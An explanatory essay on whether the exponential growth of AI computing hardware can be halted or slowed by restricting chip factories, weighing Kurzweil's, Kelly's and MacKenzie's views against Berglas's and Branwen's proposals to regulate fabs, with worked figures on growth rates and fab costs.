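# The exponential growth of computing hardware, and whether limits on chip production can stop it

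## Chips, chip factories and the quantities that grow

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits, made mostly of microscopic switches called transistors. For about sixty years the industry has put more transistors on each chip, shipped more chips and charged less for each calculation, and on most measures the gains have compounded. Some writers infer that nothing done to chips or chip factories could halt this growth. Others answer that the growth now depends on a few factories and suppliers, which governments could restrict. The argument has drawn more attention recently because computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence.

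A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its graph gets steeper and steeper, but becomes a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The speed of growth is usually given as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years. *AI chips*, a regularly updated set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that newly sold AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles every 0.693 / 0.916 ≈ 0.76 years, or about nine months.

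At that growth rate of 2.5 times a year, each year's output is larger than the output of all earlier years combined. If this year's output is 1, the earlier years add up to 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + 1/2.5³ + ..., which is two thirds. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Gordon Moore (2006), the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, describes the same thing happening during part of the 1970s, when the industry built more transistors each year than had existed at the start of that year.

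### Five quantities under one name

People who argue about "the curve" may mean any of five quantities, and much of the confusion comes from switching between them.

Transistors per chip measures how many transistors a factory can print on one piece of silicon. It is not directly connected to how many chips people buy.

Price-performance is computing speed per unit of money. The speed of AI chips is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares two flagship AI chips from the American designer Nvidia, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022. The P100 cost $5,700 and the H100 $34,000, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Some of the past decade's gains came from calculating with less precise numbers, but by 2025 this method could yield little further improvement.

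Annual additions are the computing capacity of all AI chips sold in a year, and the installed stock is the capacity of all AI chips in service. Chips differ in computing capacity, so both quantities need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100 chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an installed stock of 15 million H100-equivalents as of January 2026. The count comes from sales, so it can include chips that owners have since retired.

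The compute used to train a model is a total number of operations (FLOP), not a rate (FLOP/s). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 33% to training for longer and only 27% to faster chips.

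These quantities can move in different directions at the same time, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a legal ceiling keeps an industry's output at one million identical AI chips a year for three years. Transistors per chip and annual additions to the stock stay flat, but the installed stock grows from one million chips to three million, ignoring breakdowns. If the largest developer uses a tenth of the stock for one training run in the first year and half of it in the third, its run grows from 100,000 chips to 1.5 million, and training compute rises fifteenfold for runs of equal length. Meanwhile, buyers bid up the price of a chip, so price-performance gets worse.

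Real figures also diverge, though less dramatically. Epoch AI estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centres, by about 65% in units and about 100% in computing capacity. Capacity grew faster because the newer chips were more powerful. Over one year, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times on an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. Anyone proposing to cap "chips" therefore has to specify which of these quantities the cap applies to.

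### From design to server

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The first step in making one is to design it. Nvidia is the largest designer, and its chips provide over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's count. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design their own. Engineers specify what the chip should do, write an abstract model of its logic, and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to IAPS. Engineers design for one manufacturing process, using specifications supplied by the factory, so another manufacturer cannot simply use the finished layout.

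Most chip designers own no factory. They send their layouts to a company that does, which for nearly all AI chips is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and the leading-edge node is the most advanced process in volume production at a given time. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced lines, but Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC. US export controls restricted Huawei from using TSMC, and it relies on a separate supply chain that accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

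Inside the fab, machines coat a wafer 300 millimetres across with a light-sensitive chemical, project a circuit pattern onto it from a stencil called a photomask, develop the coating like photographic film, and etch away the material left exposed. Other machines implant impurities that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface and deposit the next layer. The cycle repeats until the transistors are complete, then continues for the metal wiring above them. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a speck of contamination at any of them can ruin a chip. The yield, which is the share of chips without defects, largely determines whether the fab makes money.

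The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of about 13 nanometres. Nothing is fully transparent at that wavelength, so the machine steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. While the technology was still in development, Moore wrote that the mirror surfaces would have to be better than those of the Hubble Space Telescope. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines.

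For AI work, a processor needs fast memory beside it. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips connected vertically through the silicon. HBM is the most expensive component of the finished product, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the HBM used in AI chips. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one module. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places an H100 processor alongside six stacks of HBM. Other firms have packaging methods that serve similar purposes, but a designer who has planned a chip around CoWoS cannot switch quickly.

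Finally, electronics manufacturers mount the modules on circuit boards, build the boards into servers and ship the servers to data centres. Many firms can do this, including the Taiwanese contract manufacturers Foxconn and Quanta, and nobody in the dispute treats it as the hard part.

Making chips costs little compared with what it supports. Epoch AI estimates that four large chip designers together spent about $53 billion in 2025 on processor dies, packaging, memory and assembly, not counting the data centres around them. But these steps depend on each other, so output can grow only as fast as the slowest of them, which in late 2025 was probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

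### Moore's law and Rock's law

Moore's law began as an argument about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reasoned that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But once the chip becomes too complex, so many copies are defective that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, some number of components per chip therefore minimizes the cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and extrapolated the trend to 65,000 by 1975.

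The forecast roughly held. Ten years later, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Since 1959 the component count had risen about 65,000-fold. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32 times. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices that wasted less of the surface. The newest memory chips had hardly any wasted area left to remove, so he expected at most another factor of four from this source and predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Over ten years, that slower pace multiplies a quantity by 32, compared with 1,024 for annual doubling.

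When people use "Moore's law" in an exact sense, they now usually mean the two-year version. Moore (1995) remarked in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that the name had come to cover almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper. This loose usage matters because one of the trends it covers can stop while another continues. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* shows that the cost of a transistor tracked Moore's law fairly well from 2004 until about 2012 and then levelled off, even though chips kept gaining transistors.

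Moore's 1995 talk also described exponential growth in the cost of making chips. When Intel set up its first factory in 1968, a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000. Moore expected that to reach $12 million within a couple of years of the talk, a thousandfold rise in under three decades. The new machines processed no more wafers per hour than the old ones, though each wafer had sixteen times the area. Plants then under construction would cost more than $2 billion. Moore worried that capital costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue, and he came to think that money would determine the pace of progress.

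The cost of a new chip factory (fab) doubles every few years, a pattern called Rock's law after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) puts the doubling time at four years. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the vulnerability of chip production, collects many of the prices below.

| Year | Fab | Cost in dollars of the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
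| 1995 | Plants then under construction | over $2 billion | Moore |
| 1998 | Typical new fab | $1.5 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2004 | Typical new fab | $2 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2010 | Typical new fab | $5 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2012 | TSMC's Fab 15 | over $9.3 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2017 | Fab for the 7-nanometre process | $10–12 billion | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
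| 2023 | State-of-the-art fab, with process research | up to $20 billion | Stanford Emerging Technology Review |

The 1998 figure is below the 1995 one because the plants differ in size and the estimators count different things. Still, the table suggests that Rock's law is a poor numerical forecast. If the price of a fab had doubled every four years from $2 billion in 1995, it would have reached $256 billion in 2023. It actually rose about tenfold, or doubled every eight and a half years, before adjusting for inflation.

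*Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2003 objection from Ross that fabs cost about the same as in the late 1990s but handled more wafers per hour. Ross also argued that the value of the output is what matters, so even a $100 billion fab would be profitable if it made transistors cheaply enough. That seems right as economics, but it doesn't make the plant any easier to finance. TSMC typically puts 30–50% of its revenue into capital spending, according to Conversable Economist, and few companies can do the same. The essay also cites a count of 20 manufacturers at the old 130-nanometre process and five at 22/20 nanometres.

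### Why a new fab takes years

A leading-edge fab usually takes three to five years to go from the decision to build to volume production. Construction accounts for part of that time. For Fab 42 in Arizona, Intel planned to use 24,000 tons of steel reinforcing bar, excavate 875,000 cubic yards of earth and bring in a crane delivered in about 250 truckloads. It expected the job to take 10.5 million hours of labour, which is more than 5,000 people working full time for a year. A fab can also need tens of miles of pipe for ultrapure water and as much power as a small town. Builders have to clean the materials for its clean rooms before bringing them in.

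A finished factory building can't make chips until its equipment is installed and working. When Intel halted work on Fab 42 in January 2014, it had completed about $1 billion of construction on a project expected to cost over $10 billion. The owner still has to order, install and calibrate the equipment, and the supplier of an EUV machine has other customers to serve and must wait for its own parts. Engineers then run test wafers through the hundreds of steps, fix what went wrong and repeat the process until the yield is high enough for commercial production. Companies shorten the wait by overlapping these stages, at the risk of building the wrong thing. Moore noted in 1995 that firms were already building plants for a process still in development.

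The number of leading-edge fabs operating three years from now depends mostly on decisions companies have already made. A boom in demand cannot quickly produce new fabs, and a ban on new fabs would take years to affect the supply of chips.

### What "stop" and "supply restriction" mean

The claim that the growth of computing hardware cannot be stopped may mean that nobody can halt it, that nobody can slow it, or that nobody can do more than delay it. If annual additions of hardware grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, after four years they reach about 39 times their starting level. They reach about 16 times that level if the industry loses the first year and then resumes at the old rate, and about 6 times if the doubling time lengthens from nine months to eighteen. If growth halts, annual additions stay at their starting level.

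The lost year is a level shift, in which growth resumes at the old rate from a lower level and the industry reaches every later milestone one year late. The longer doubling time is a slope change, and the gap it opens keeps widening for as long as the slower growth lasts. A halt has to be defined more carefully, because freezing annual additions leaves the installed stock rising, as in the invented example. To freeze the stock, a government would have to limit production to replacing worn-out chips.

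"Supply restriction" is just as inexact. It can mean a legal limit on how many chips, wafers or units of computing capacity firms may make worldwide. Designers could get around a limit on chips or wafers, though not one on capacity, by getting more computing out of each chip or wafer. It can also mean a ban on new fabs, which would still let owners refit the ones they have (Intel spent $2 billion on its Fab 11X in 2007 and another $2.5 billion by 2010) or switch production from phone chips to AI chips. Or it can mean cutting off one country, as the United States has tried to do to China with controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022. That restricts the country's own stock, but world output need not fall, because other customers can buy the chips it would have bought.

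Someone who says chip controls have failed and someone who says they would work may therefore be talking about different restrictions and different growth curves. The full question is whether a world production limit, a ban on new fabs or the exclusion of one country would stop, slow or only delay the growth of annual additions and of the installed stock.

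## The case that the growth cannot be stopped

The best-known version of the claim comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he describes technology as an evolutionary process in which people use each generation of tools to make a better one. The better tools speed up the work, so progress compounds. For example, engineers design new chips with software that runs on older ones. Kurzweil adds that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the rate of growth itself rises.

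### Five technologies on one curve

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. For each machine, he plots the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. This measures price-performance and leaves out how many machines were built.

The machines belong to five successive technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of wartime codebreakers, vacuum-tube computers, computers made from separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the integrated circuits. According to Kurzweil, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His choice of machines affects how sharply the curve bends, but his argument that the growth cannot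 be stopped depends only on the claim that it continued through four changes of technology.

He expects any single technology to follow an S-curve, with slow growth, then a steep rise, then a plateau. He predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and that computing would keep growing because a sixth technology would take over. He favoured three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, and also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as candidates.

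Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth always runs out of something, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run short of food and space. He answers that technology draws on its own accumulated tools and on human ingenuity in a changing market, and that neither has a limit that matters here. Matter and energy are limited, but he expects this to become a problem only in a couple of centuries. He does not list factories or suppliers among the resources.

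### What the equations leave out

Kurzweil put the argument into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *V* is the speed of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He first assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

He then assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, because better computers help people learn faster:

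d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Substituting one into the other gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so *W* = *W*₀ exp(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), where *W*₀ is the initial knowledge. *V* grows at the same rate, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (*c*₁*c*₂). If speed doubles every year, *c*₁*c*₂ is about 0.69.

Restricting supply cannot slow growth in the model, because the model assumes that knowledge depends on how much computing a dollar buys, regardless of how many computers exist. If a government let manufacturers build only one computer of each new generation, knowledge would grow exactly as fast as if they had built a billion. The two equations have no terms for factories, money or permission, so the model cannot represent a shortage of any of them.

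Kurzweil's fuller version does include money. He adds *N*, the resources that people devote to computation, and makes knowledge grow in proportion to *N* times *V*. But he simply assumes that *N* grows exponentially too. The growth rate of knowledge is then *c*₁*c*₂*N*, which rises exponentially, and the result is double exponential growth. (His 2001 essay has an earlier attempt at this formula in which the exponent grows only with the square of time. That is faster than exponential growth but is not a double exponential.)

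Without the assumption about *N*, the same equations give a different result. Dollars multiplied by computing per dollar is the total amount of computing in use, as Kurzweil notes in the 2001 essay. If a legal ceiling held that total at a fixed level *K*, the equation would become d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*K*, and knowledge would grow in a straight line. If knowledge had been doubling every year before the ceiling, it would increase about eightfold over the next ten years, compared with 1,024-fold if the doubling had continued. A ceiling on annual additions would be looser. The installed stock would grow in a straight line and knowledge roughly with the square of time, which is still slower than any exponential in the long run. Kurzweil's extended model therefore implies that a production limit would stop the exponential growth, provided someone could enforce it.

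None of this is evidence about real chips. Kurzweil does not measure *W*, and the curve he fits to the historical machines depends only on the calendar year and three fitted constants. A good fit could show that growth accelerated, but not that it did so because knowledge helps produce more knowledge.

Kurzweil also claims in the appendix that economic shocks have no lasting effect. He treats recessions, including the Great Depression, as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. This is a stronger claim than saying that growth resumes at its old rate from a lower level, because it means the economy also recovers the growth it lost. But Kurzweil is describing the economy, not computing hardware. A slump also differs from a production limit. Factories and workers left idle by a slump can be used again when demand returns, whereas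 under a long production limit companies never build the additional factories.

### Physics or shared expectation

Kurzweil's feedback explains why computing should grow exponentially, but not why it should grow so steadily. The technology writer Kevin Kelly addresses that question in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable*, an essay from about 2009 on his site The Technium.

Two people close to the trend thought it depended heavily on belief. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who named Moore's law, told interviewers it was about human belief and was not a law of physics. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a road map of what the industry needed to achieve and by when, and the industry's suppliers worked to those dates.

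Kelly objects that belief alone cannot be enough. Investors would have liked solar panels and batteries to improve as fast as chips, but when he wrote, neither had. Solar is a weaker example now, because panel prices fell steeply in the 2010s. He also points out that some of these trends began before anyone believed in them. Magnetic storage began improving exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore published his forecast, and Kurzweil's curve goes back to around 1900.

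Kelly attributes the growth to the physics of small things. When engineers shrink a transistor, it becomes faster and cheaper and uses less power, with few trade-offs. Scaling up has no such advantage. A bigger aircraft, for example, needs more energy. He thinks any civilisation that discovered microelectronics would find the same path.

But he does not think it would travel at the same speed. He cites figures from Larry Roberts, the principal architect of the early internet's predecessor, showing that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until US deregulation in about 1993, then every 12 months. Over ten years, the slower rate makes communication about 2.9 times cheaper and the faster rate makes it 1,024 times cheaper. New fibre-optic equipment arrived at about the same time, so deregulation does not explain all of the change. Hard disks are a clearer example of competition speeding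 up progress. From 1956 to 1991 IBM, which owned the patents, set the pace of improvement in storage density at about 25% a year, which kept its profits comfortable. Competitors whose disks were improving faster then pushed it to aim for 60%.

Kelly also imagines a conspiracy to halt Moore's law. The conspirators could announce that it was over, but their plan would fail if a single maverick kept going. They could also mismanage the economy, but he suspects that even a worldwide Soviet system would have discovered the benefits of shrinking circuits, only more slowly. He concludes that Moore's law is something "we don't have much sway over, other than its doubling period". But lengthening the doubling period would slow the growth, and neither of his scenarios involves restricting the factories that make chips.

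The sociologist Donald MacKenzie defends a view close to the one Kelly rejects. In *Knowing Machines*, his 1996 book of essays, he accepts that technological trends have momentum but denies that it ever comes from the technology itself. He argues that trends last partly because engineers, managers and investors expect them to last and plan accordingly.

MacKenzie's evidence comes from supercomputers. For about two decades, people in the field broadly agreed on how fast the machines would improve, for instance tenfold every five years. The ETA10's designer told MacKenzie he had decided the machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect a roughly fourfold gain from better components, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors. The shared forecast also discouraged designers from aiming much higher, because that meant a greater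 risk of failure and a machine few customers could afford.

MacKenzie thinks belief can sustain only some trends, and he grants that the material world helps determine which expectations come true. He had not tested the idea on chips, and he complained that almost no one had published research on what caused Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law* combines the two accounts: material constraints limit how fast engineers can learn to miniaturise circuits, while consumer demand and public pronouncements also affect the pace.

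The evidence best fits a combination of the two accounts. Kelly's dates show that shared expectations did not start all of these trends, while the telecoms and hard-disk figures suggest that laws and companies can greatly change how fast the trends proceed. The disagreement matters because it affects how well a restriction would work. If Kelly is right, the next improvement is always there to find, and any lapse in enforcement lets growth resume. But if MacKenzie is right, firms keep up because they expect their competitors to, so a credible limit on all of them would remove much of the pressure.

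### Demand and rival states

A simpler argument relies on economics rather than evolution or physics. *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, argued that governments could delay some kinds of AI by regulating chip factories. Critics responded in 2012 that the world wants chips and will pay to replace any supply it loses. When a plant stops producing, prices rise, other plants produce more, and buyers give up their least valuable uses. Investors decide whether to build a new plant based on how much it would earn, not what the lost one cost, and a shortage raises those earnings.

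Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and earns $4 billion a year on sales of $10 billion. If a shortage doubled chip prices while costs and volume stayed the same, the fab would earn $14 billion a year. Its owner would then recover the investment in under eighteen months of operation instead of five years.

One critic added that fabs were cheap compared with what customers could be made to pay, since many would pay ten times as much for a computer if they had no cheaper alternative. The reply at the time was that a tenfold rise in processor prices would be catastrophic for data centres, and that the most expensive Intel processor at a large online shop cost only $1,050. The critic's argument has held up better, since a decade later Nvidia built the world's largest AI chip business on products like the $34,000 H100.

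The critics also doubted that governments would cooperate. If some countries banned better chips, others would see a chance to get ahead, and anyone short of computing power would be tempted to smuggle them. Countries have struggled to agree on cutting carbon emissions for a similar reason: each bears the burden of its own cuts. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which seemed a more hopeful precedent, let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Those states had the motive and the power to enforce the treaty, whereas a chip limit would immediately hurt the leading producers.

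Anthony Berglas proposed limiting computer hardware to hold back AI, but later told other researchers that he no longer believed this could be done effectively. Their one-sentence report doesn't include his reasons, so it adds little to the argument that the growth cannot be stopped.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. Better computers help people build still better computers, so progress compounds.
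2. When one way of making computers runs out or is blocked, another replaces it.
3. Demand is strong enough to pay for replacing any lost supplier.
4. Some capable state will always keep going, because it gains an advantage if others stop.
5. The growth has already survived a century of depressions, wars and technical limits, so it would survive a deliberate restriction.

If all five hold, a restriction could at most delay the growth.

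Computers help engineers design computers, but the work still takes many people. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives the example of Intel's Pentium 4, a chip with 42 million transistors that occupied hundreds of engineers throughout a five-year project, even with automated design tools. Factories then have to make the chips. The feedback that speeds up growth therefore depends on factories, and a shortage of chips would weaken it.

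Computing has an impressive history of new methods replacing old ones, and people who predicted the end of Moore's law have often been wrong. Kelly recalls that IBM scientists gave it ten more years in 1978 and again in 1988, and that Moore expected it to end at 250 nanometres, a size the industry passed in 1997. When clock speeds stopped rising in the early 2000s because chips were overheating, designers put several processors on one chip. But these were all technical obstacles, and anyone was free to invest in a way around them. A legal ceiling on computing capacity could also apply to any new method.

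Replacement technologies have not recently freed the industry from its main suppliers, either. Computing has become partly three-dimensional, as Kurzweil expected, in the stacked memory beside AI processors. But this is still silicon from a few large manufacturers, and nanotubes, optical circuits and DNA have not displaced it. Kelly's defense of the trend is that when one curve flattens, people start caring about a different quantity and plot that instead, so Moore's law "redefined" never ends. That may describe the past accurately, but the claim is too flexible for a government to use in judging whether a limit on one particular quantity would hold.

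The argument from demand works well for accidents such as a fire or a bankruptcy, which raise prices and so attract new investment. A legal limit also raises prices, but it forbids the investment that would bring them down. Existing producers may even come to favor the limit, since they collect the higher price without having to build anything. Demand can overcome the limit only if someone can build outside its reach, so this argument depends on the one about rival states.

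Rivalry is therefore the most important premise, and it is hard to know in advance whether it holds. Few countries host the critical suppliers, so a restriction could start with few signatories. China's separate supply chain, which has a 6% share, would have to grow about seventeenfold to match the world's 2025 output of AI chips. But China has strong reasons to expand it, and signatories would have to trust one another for years. Defenders of restriction point out that people once expected nuclear weapons to spread to most countries within decades, but they did not.

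MacKenzie gives a reason to distrust confident predictions that nobody will hold back. Some people objected to making nuclear missiles more accurate because accuracy might make a first strike attractive. Many of them felt unable to resist because they assumed that greater accuracy was inevitable and that arms control could not stop it. MacKenzie argues that their failure to resist helped make it possible. Governments that assume a chip agreement must fail could make it fail in the same way.

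Branwen replies that Moore's law had lasted more than sixty years without anyone seriously trying to slow it. Any opponents it had were limited to ordinary commercial methods. The industry was also unusually lucky. There was no major war in the countries that mattered, and governments subsidized research generously, first because computers gave the United States an advantage over the Soviet Union and later because they had become central to the US economy. Branwen wrote this before the US export controls on China, but those controls do not limit world production.

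A small calculation shows how much this reply weakens the historical evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that the growth is unstoppable, meaning that it would survive a serious attempt to stop it. Suppose also that sixty years of unopposed growth had a 95% chance of happening if the trend is unstoppable and a 90% chance if it is not. Seeing those sixty years should then raise the probability that it is unstoppable to only about 51%. If governments had seriously tried to stop the growth and failed, and a stoppable trend had only a 20% chance of surviving such an attempt, the probability would rise to about 83%. The figures are invented, but any reasonable choice gives the same pattern, because a trend that nobody opposes tends to continue whether or not opposition could stop it.

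Branwen also points to governments that did turn away from a technology. Ming China ended its great sea expeditions, and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms. These cases show that a government with enough political will can abandon a technology that already works. They are less encouraging for today's chip-producing countries, which have foreign competitors able to exploit such a choice. For generations, neither Ming China nor Tokugawa Japan faced a competitor like that.

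## The case that chip factories can be used to slow it

In an essay he worked on between 2009 and 2012, Anthony Berglas proposed that governments outlaw the production of faster computer chips. He based the proposal on the fact that a few programmers can write software anywhere, and anyone can copy it for almost nothing, but nobody can make an advanced processor that way.

Berglas thought that policing programmers would fail because, once AI research came close to its goal, a small team in any country could finish the work. Making new chips, however, requires large investments, many kinds of specialists and extremely precise machinery. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes him as saying that this is "certainly not something that can be done in someone's garage". He compared chips to nuclear fuel. Governments can limit the spread of atomic bombs because the fuel is much harder to make than the bomb.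 In reply to the objection that faster computers are useful, he imagined a car that runs on plutonium. It might be safe and cheap, but nobody would want plutonium scattered through society.

Berglas's plan would ban only faster processors, which leaves a large gap. If factories made more processors each year at the present speed, the computing power added annually and the total installed would both keep growing. Most of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips and training for longer, which the ban would not limit. Berglas had abandoned the idea by the time of Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, but Branwen worked out a fuller version of the argument.

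### From computing power to a few factories

Branwen discovered Berglas's proposal only after writing his own essay, and he had a narrower aim. Some people considered whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, especially dangerous, so he asked whether governments could delay it by regulating chip factories. Emulation relies on brute force, and the estimates he cites for it range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. An artificial mind designed from scratch might need much less computing power if programmers found efficient algorithms, so slower hardware would make it more likely that designed AI came first. Branwen declined to argue that governments should regulate the factories for this purpose.

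The first of the four steps in his argument is that some kinds of AI need enormous computing power. This is now true of more kinds of AI than he expected. Grok 4, which is not an emulated brain, took 5×10²⁶ operations to train. A machine running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, his lowest estimate for a brain emulation, would need about 16 years to perform that many.

Computing gets cheaper only if engineers keep improving chips and factories keep mass-producing them. If all research ended, engineers could make existing factories somewhat more efficient, but prices would soon stop falling. If research continued without factories, people would have to make chips by hand in small batches, and each advance would make a batch more expensive. Kurzweil's basic equations leave out this dependence on factories.

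Branwen then points out that a few very expensive plants make the chips. When he wrote, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. He compares the industry to a bow tie, with many suppliers on one side, many uses on the other and the plants as the knot. Production of AI chips is even more concentrated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that probably only two or three plants run the five-nanometre process used for most AI chips.

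The last step in the argument is that states can regulate these plants. They could withdraw research subsidies, pass restrictive laws or impose fines. Branwen thinks sabotage by small groups is futile and predicts that states will not attempt physical attacks, so his case depends on law and diplomacy. This step is the hardest to defend because, although governments can easily find the plants, those with authority over them also profit from them.

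### Why production would stay concentrated

Branwen argues that large fabs have far too big a cost advantage for companies to respond to regulation by building many small ones elsewhere, as they would if large plants were only slightly cheaper to run. He calls this the "scale thesis".

Part of the advantage comes from spreading fixed costs. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, lasts five years and processes 500,000 wafers a year. Building it then adds $8,000 to the cost of each wafer. A rival fab with a tenth of the capacity still needs clean rooms and at least one of every machine, so suppose it costs a quarter as much to build. That adds $20,000 per wafer.

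The rest comes from experience. In many industries, unit costs fall by a steady percentage each time total past output doubles, because workers and engineers get better at the job. Branwen cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues that found this pattern in about 60 technologies. A producer that had made 1,024 times as many chips as a newcomer would be ten doublings ahead. If each doubling cut costs by 20%, its unit cost would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the newcomer's. A newcomer could narrow the gap, though, by hiring experienced engineers and buying machines that other firms had already improved.

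Experience can also make products more reliable. Branwen takes an example from *Turing's Cathedral*, George Dyson's history of early computing. The engineers who built the IAS machine, one of the first modern computers, had to choose between ordinary vacuum tubes and expensive ones made for long life. In 1946 they ran 80 ordinary tubes, of a type called the 6J6, on a vibrating rack for 3,000 hours. Six failed, four of them within the first few hours. The engineers found that tubes made in large quantities were often more reliable than the expensive ones, and they used 1,979 6J6s in the finished computer.

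The scale thesis implies that a regulator gains whether chip production stays concentrated or spreads out. Concentrated plants remain easy to regulate, while spreading production out makes chips more expensive and slows progress, as the regulation was meant to do.

But high costs deter some builders more than others. A phone company cannot pay nine times the usual price for its processors, though a government that wants its own AI chips might. The thesis therefore makes a strong case that a restriction would slow the growth of cheap computing for everyone, and a weaker case that it would stop a determined state from making enough chips for a large AI project.

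### Could someone build a secret fab?

Branwen thinks a competitive chip factory would be difficult to build in secret. Its construction, water supply and power use, which can reach 65 megawatts, would be hard to hide.

He also looks at what people manage to produce illegally. Drug laboratories are common, but most are small and use simple methods, often a century old. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make 1,000 assault rifles of a famously simple design and ended up with one working prototype. Counterfeit electronics are harder to fit into his argument because they come from legitimate factories, which run unrecorded shifts or operate with the approval of local officials. A chip limit could fail in the same way if a known fab made more chips than its owner declared. Inspectors would have to count the output of known fabs as well as search for hidden ones.

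States have run fabs for their own purposes, but well behind the leading edge. In the late 1990s the US National Security Agency had a small plant at Fort Meade, Maryland, that processed about 1,000 wafers a month. Its smallest features measured 500 to 1,000 nanometres, two to four times the 250 nanometres that the commercial industry passed in 1997. Its official purpose was to make old components that companies no longer wanted to supply. In a 2003 paper on the migration of the US chip industry, which Branwen also cites, Lieberman rejected a leading-edge fab owned by the Pentagon because it would be expensive and would fall behind within a generation or two if commercial expertise moved to China.

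This evidence covers secret plants and small public ones. It doesn't show that a large country would fail if it built fabs openly and accepted years of losses.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Like Berglas, Branwen takes nuclear weapons as his main precedent. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1964, but only five did. Branwen counted eight nuclear-armed countries when he wrote, 67 years after Hiroshima. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who found that since 1964 as many countries had given up nuclear weapons as had acquired them.

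Branwen adds that a chip limit has a more modest goal than nuclear non-proliferation, because it only has to stop a country from continuing to double its chips' performance, not from making chips at all. He imagines North Korea trying to match Moore's law by doubling the yield of its bombs every 18 months. If it started at 50 kilotons, it would reach about 50 megatons after 15 years, roughly the size of the largest bomb anyone has tested. It would then have to design weapons that neither the United States nor Russia ever built. Countries that acquire nuclear weapons late have actually produced fairly crude ones. Branwen attributes this partly to tacit knowledge, the skills that engineers learn by doing and cannot easily write down. He concludes that the most advanced version of a technology is the easiest to suppress.

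Late entrants to chipmaking face the same difficulty, so the comparison holds here. But few governments want a 50-megaton bomb, while customers keep buying more computing power. The growth of nuclear weapons may have stalled partly because additional weapons were no longer useful. A country can also give up its bombs without losing anything its businesses use every day.

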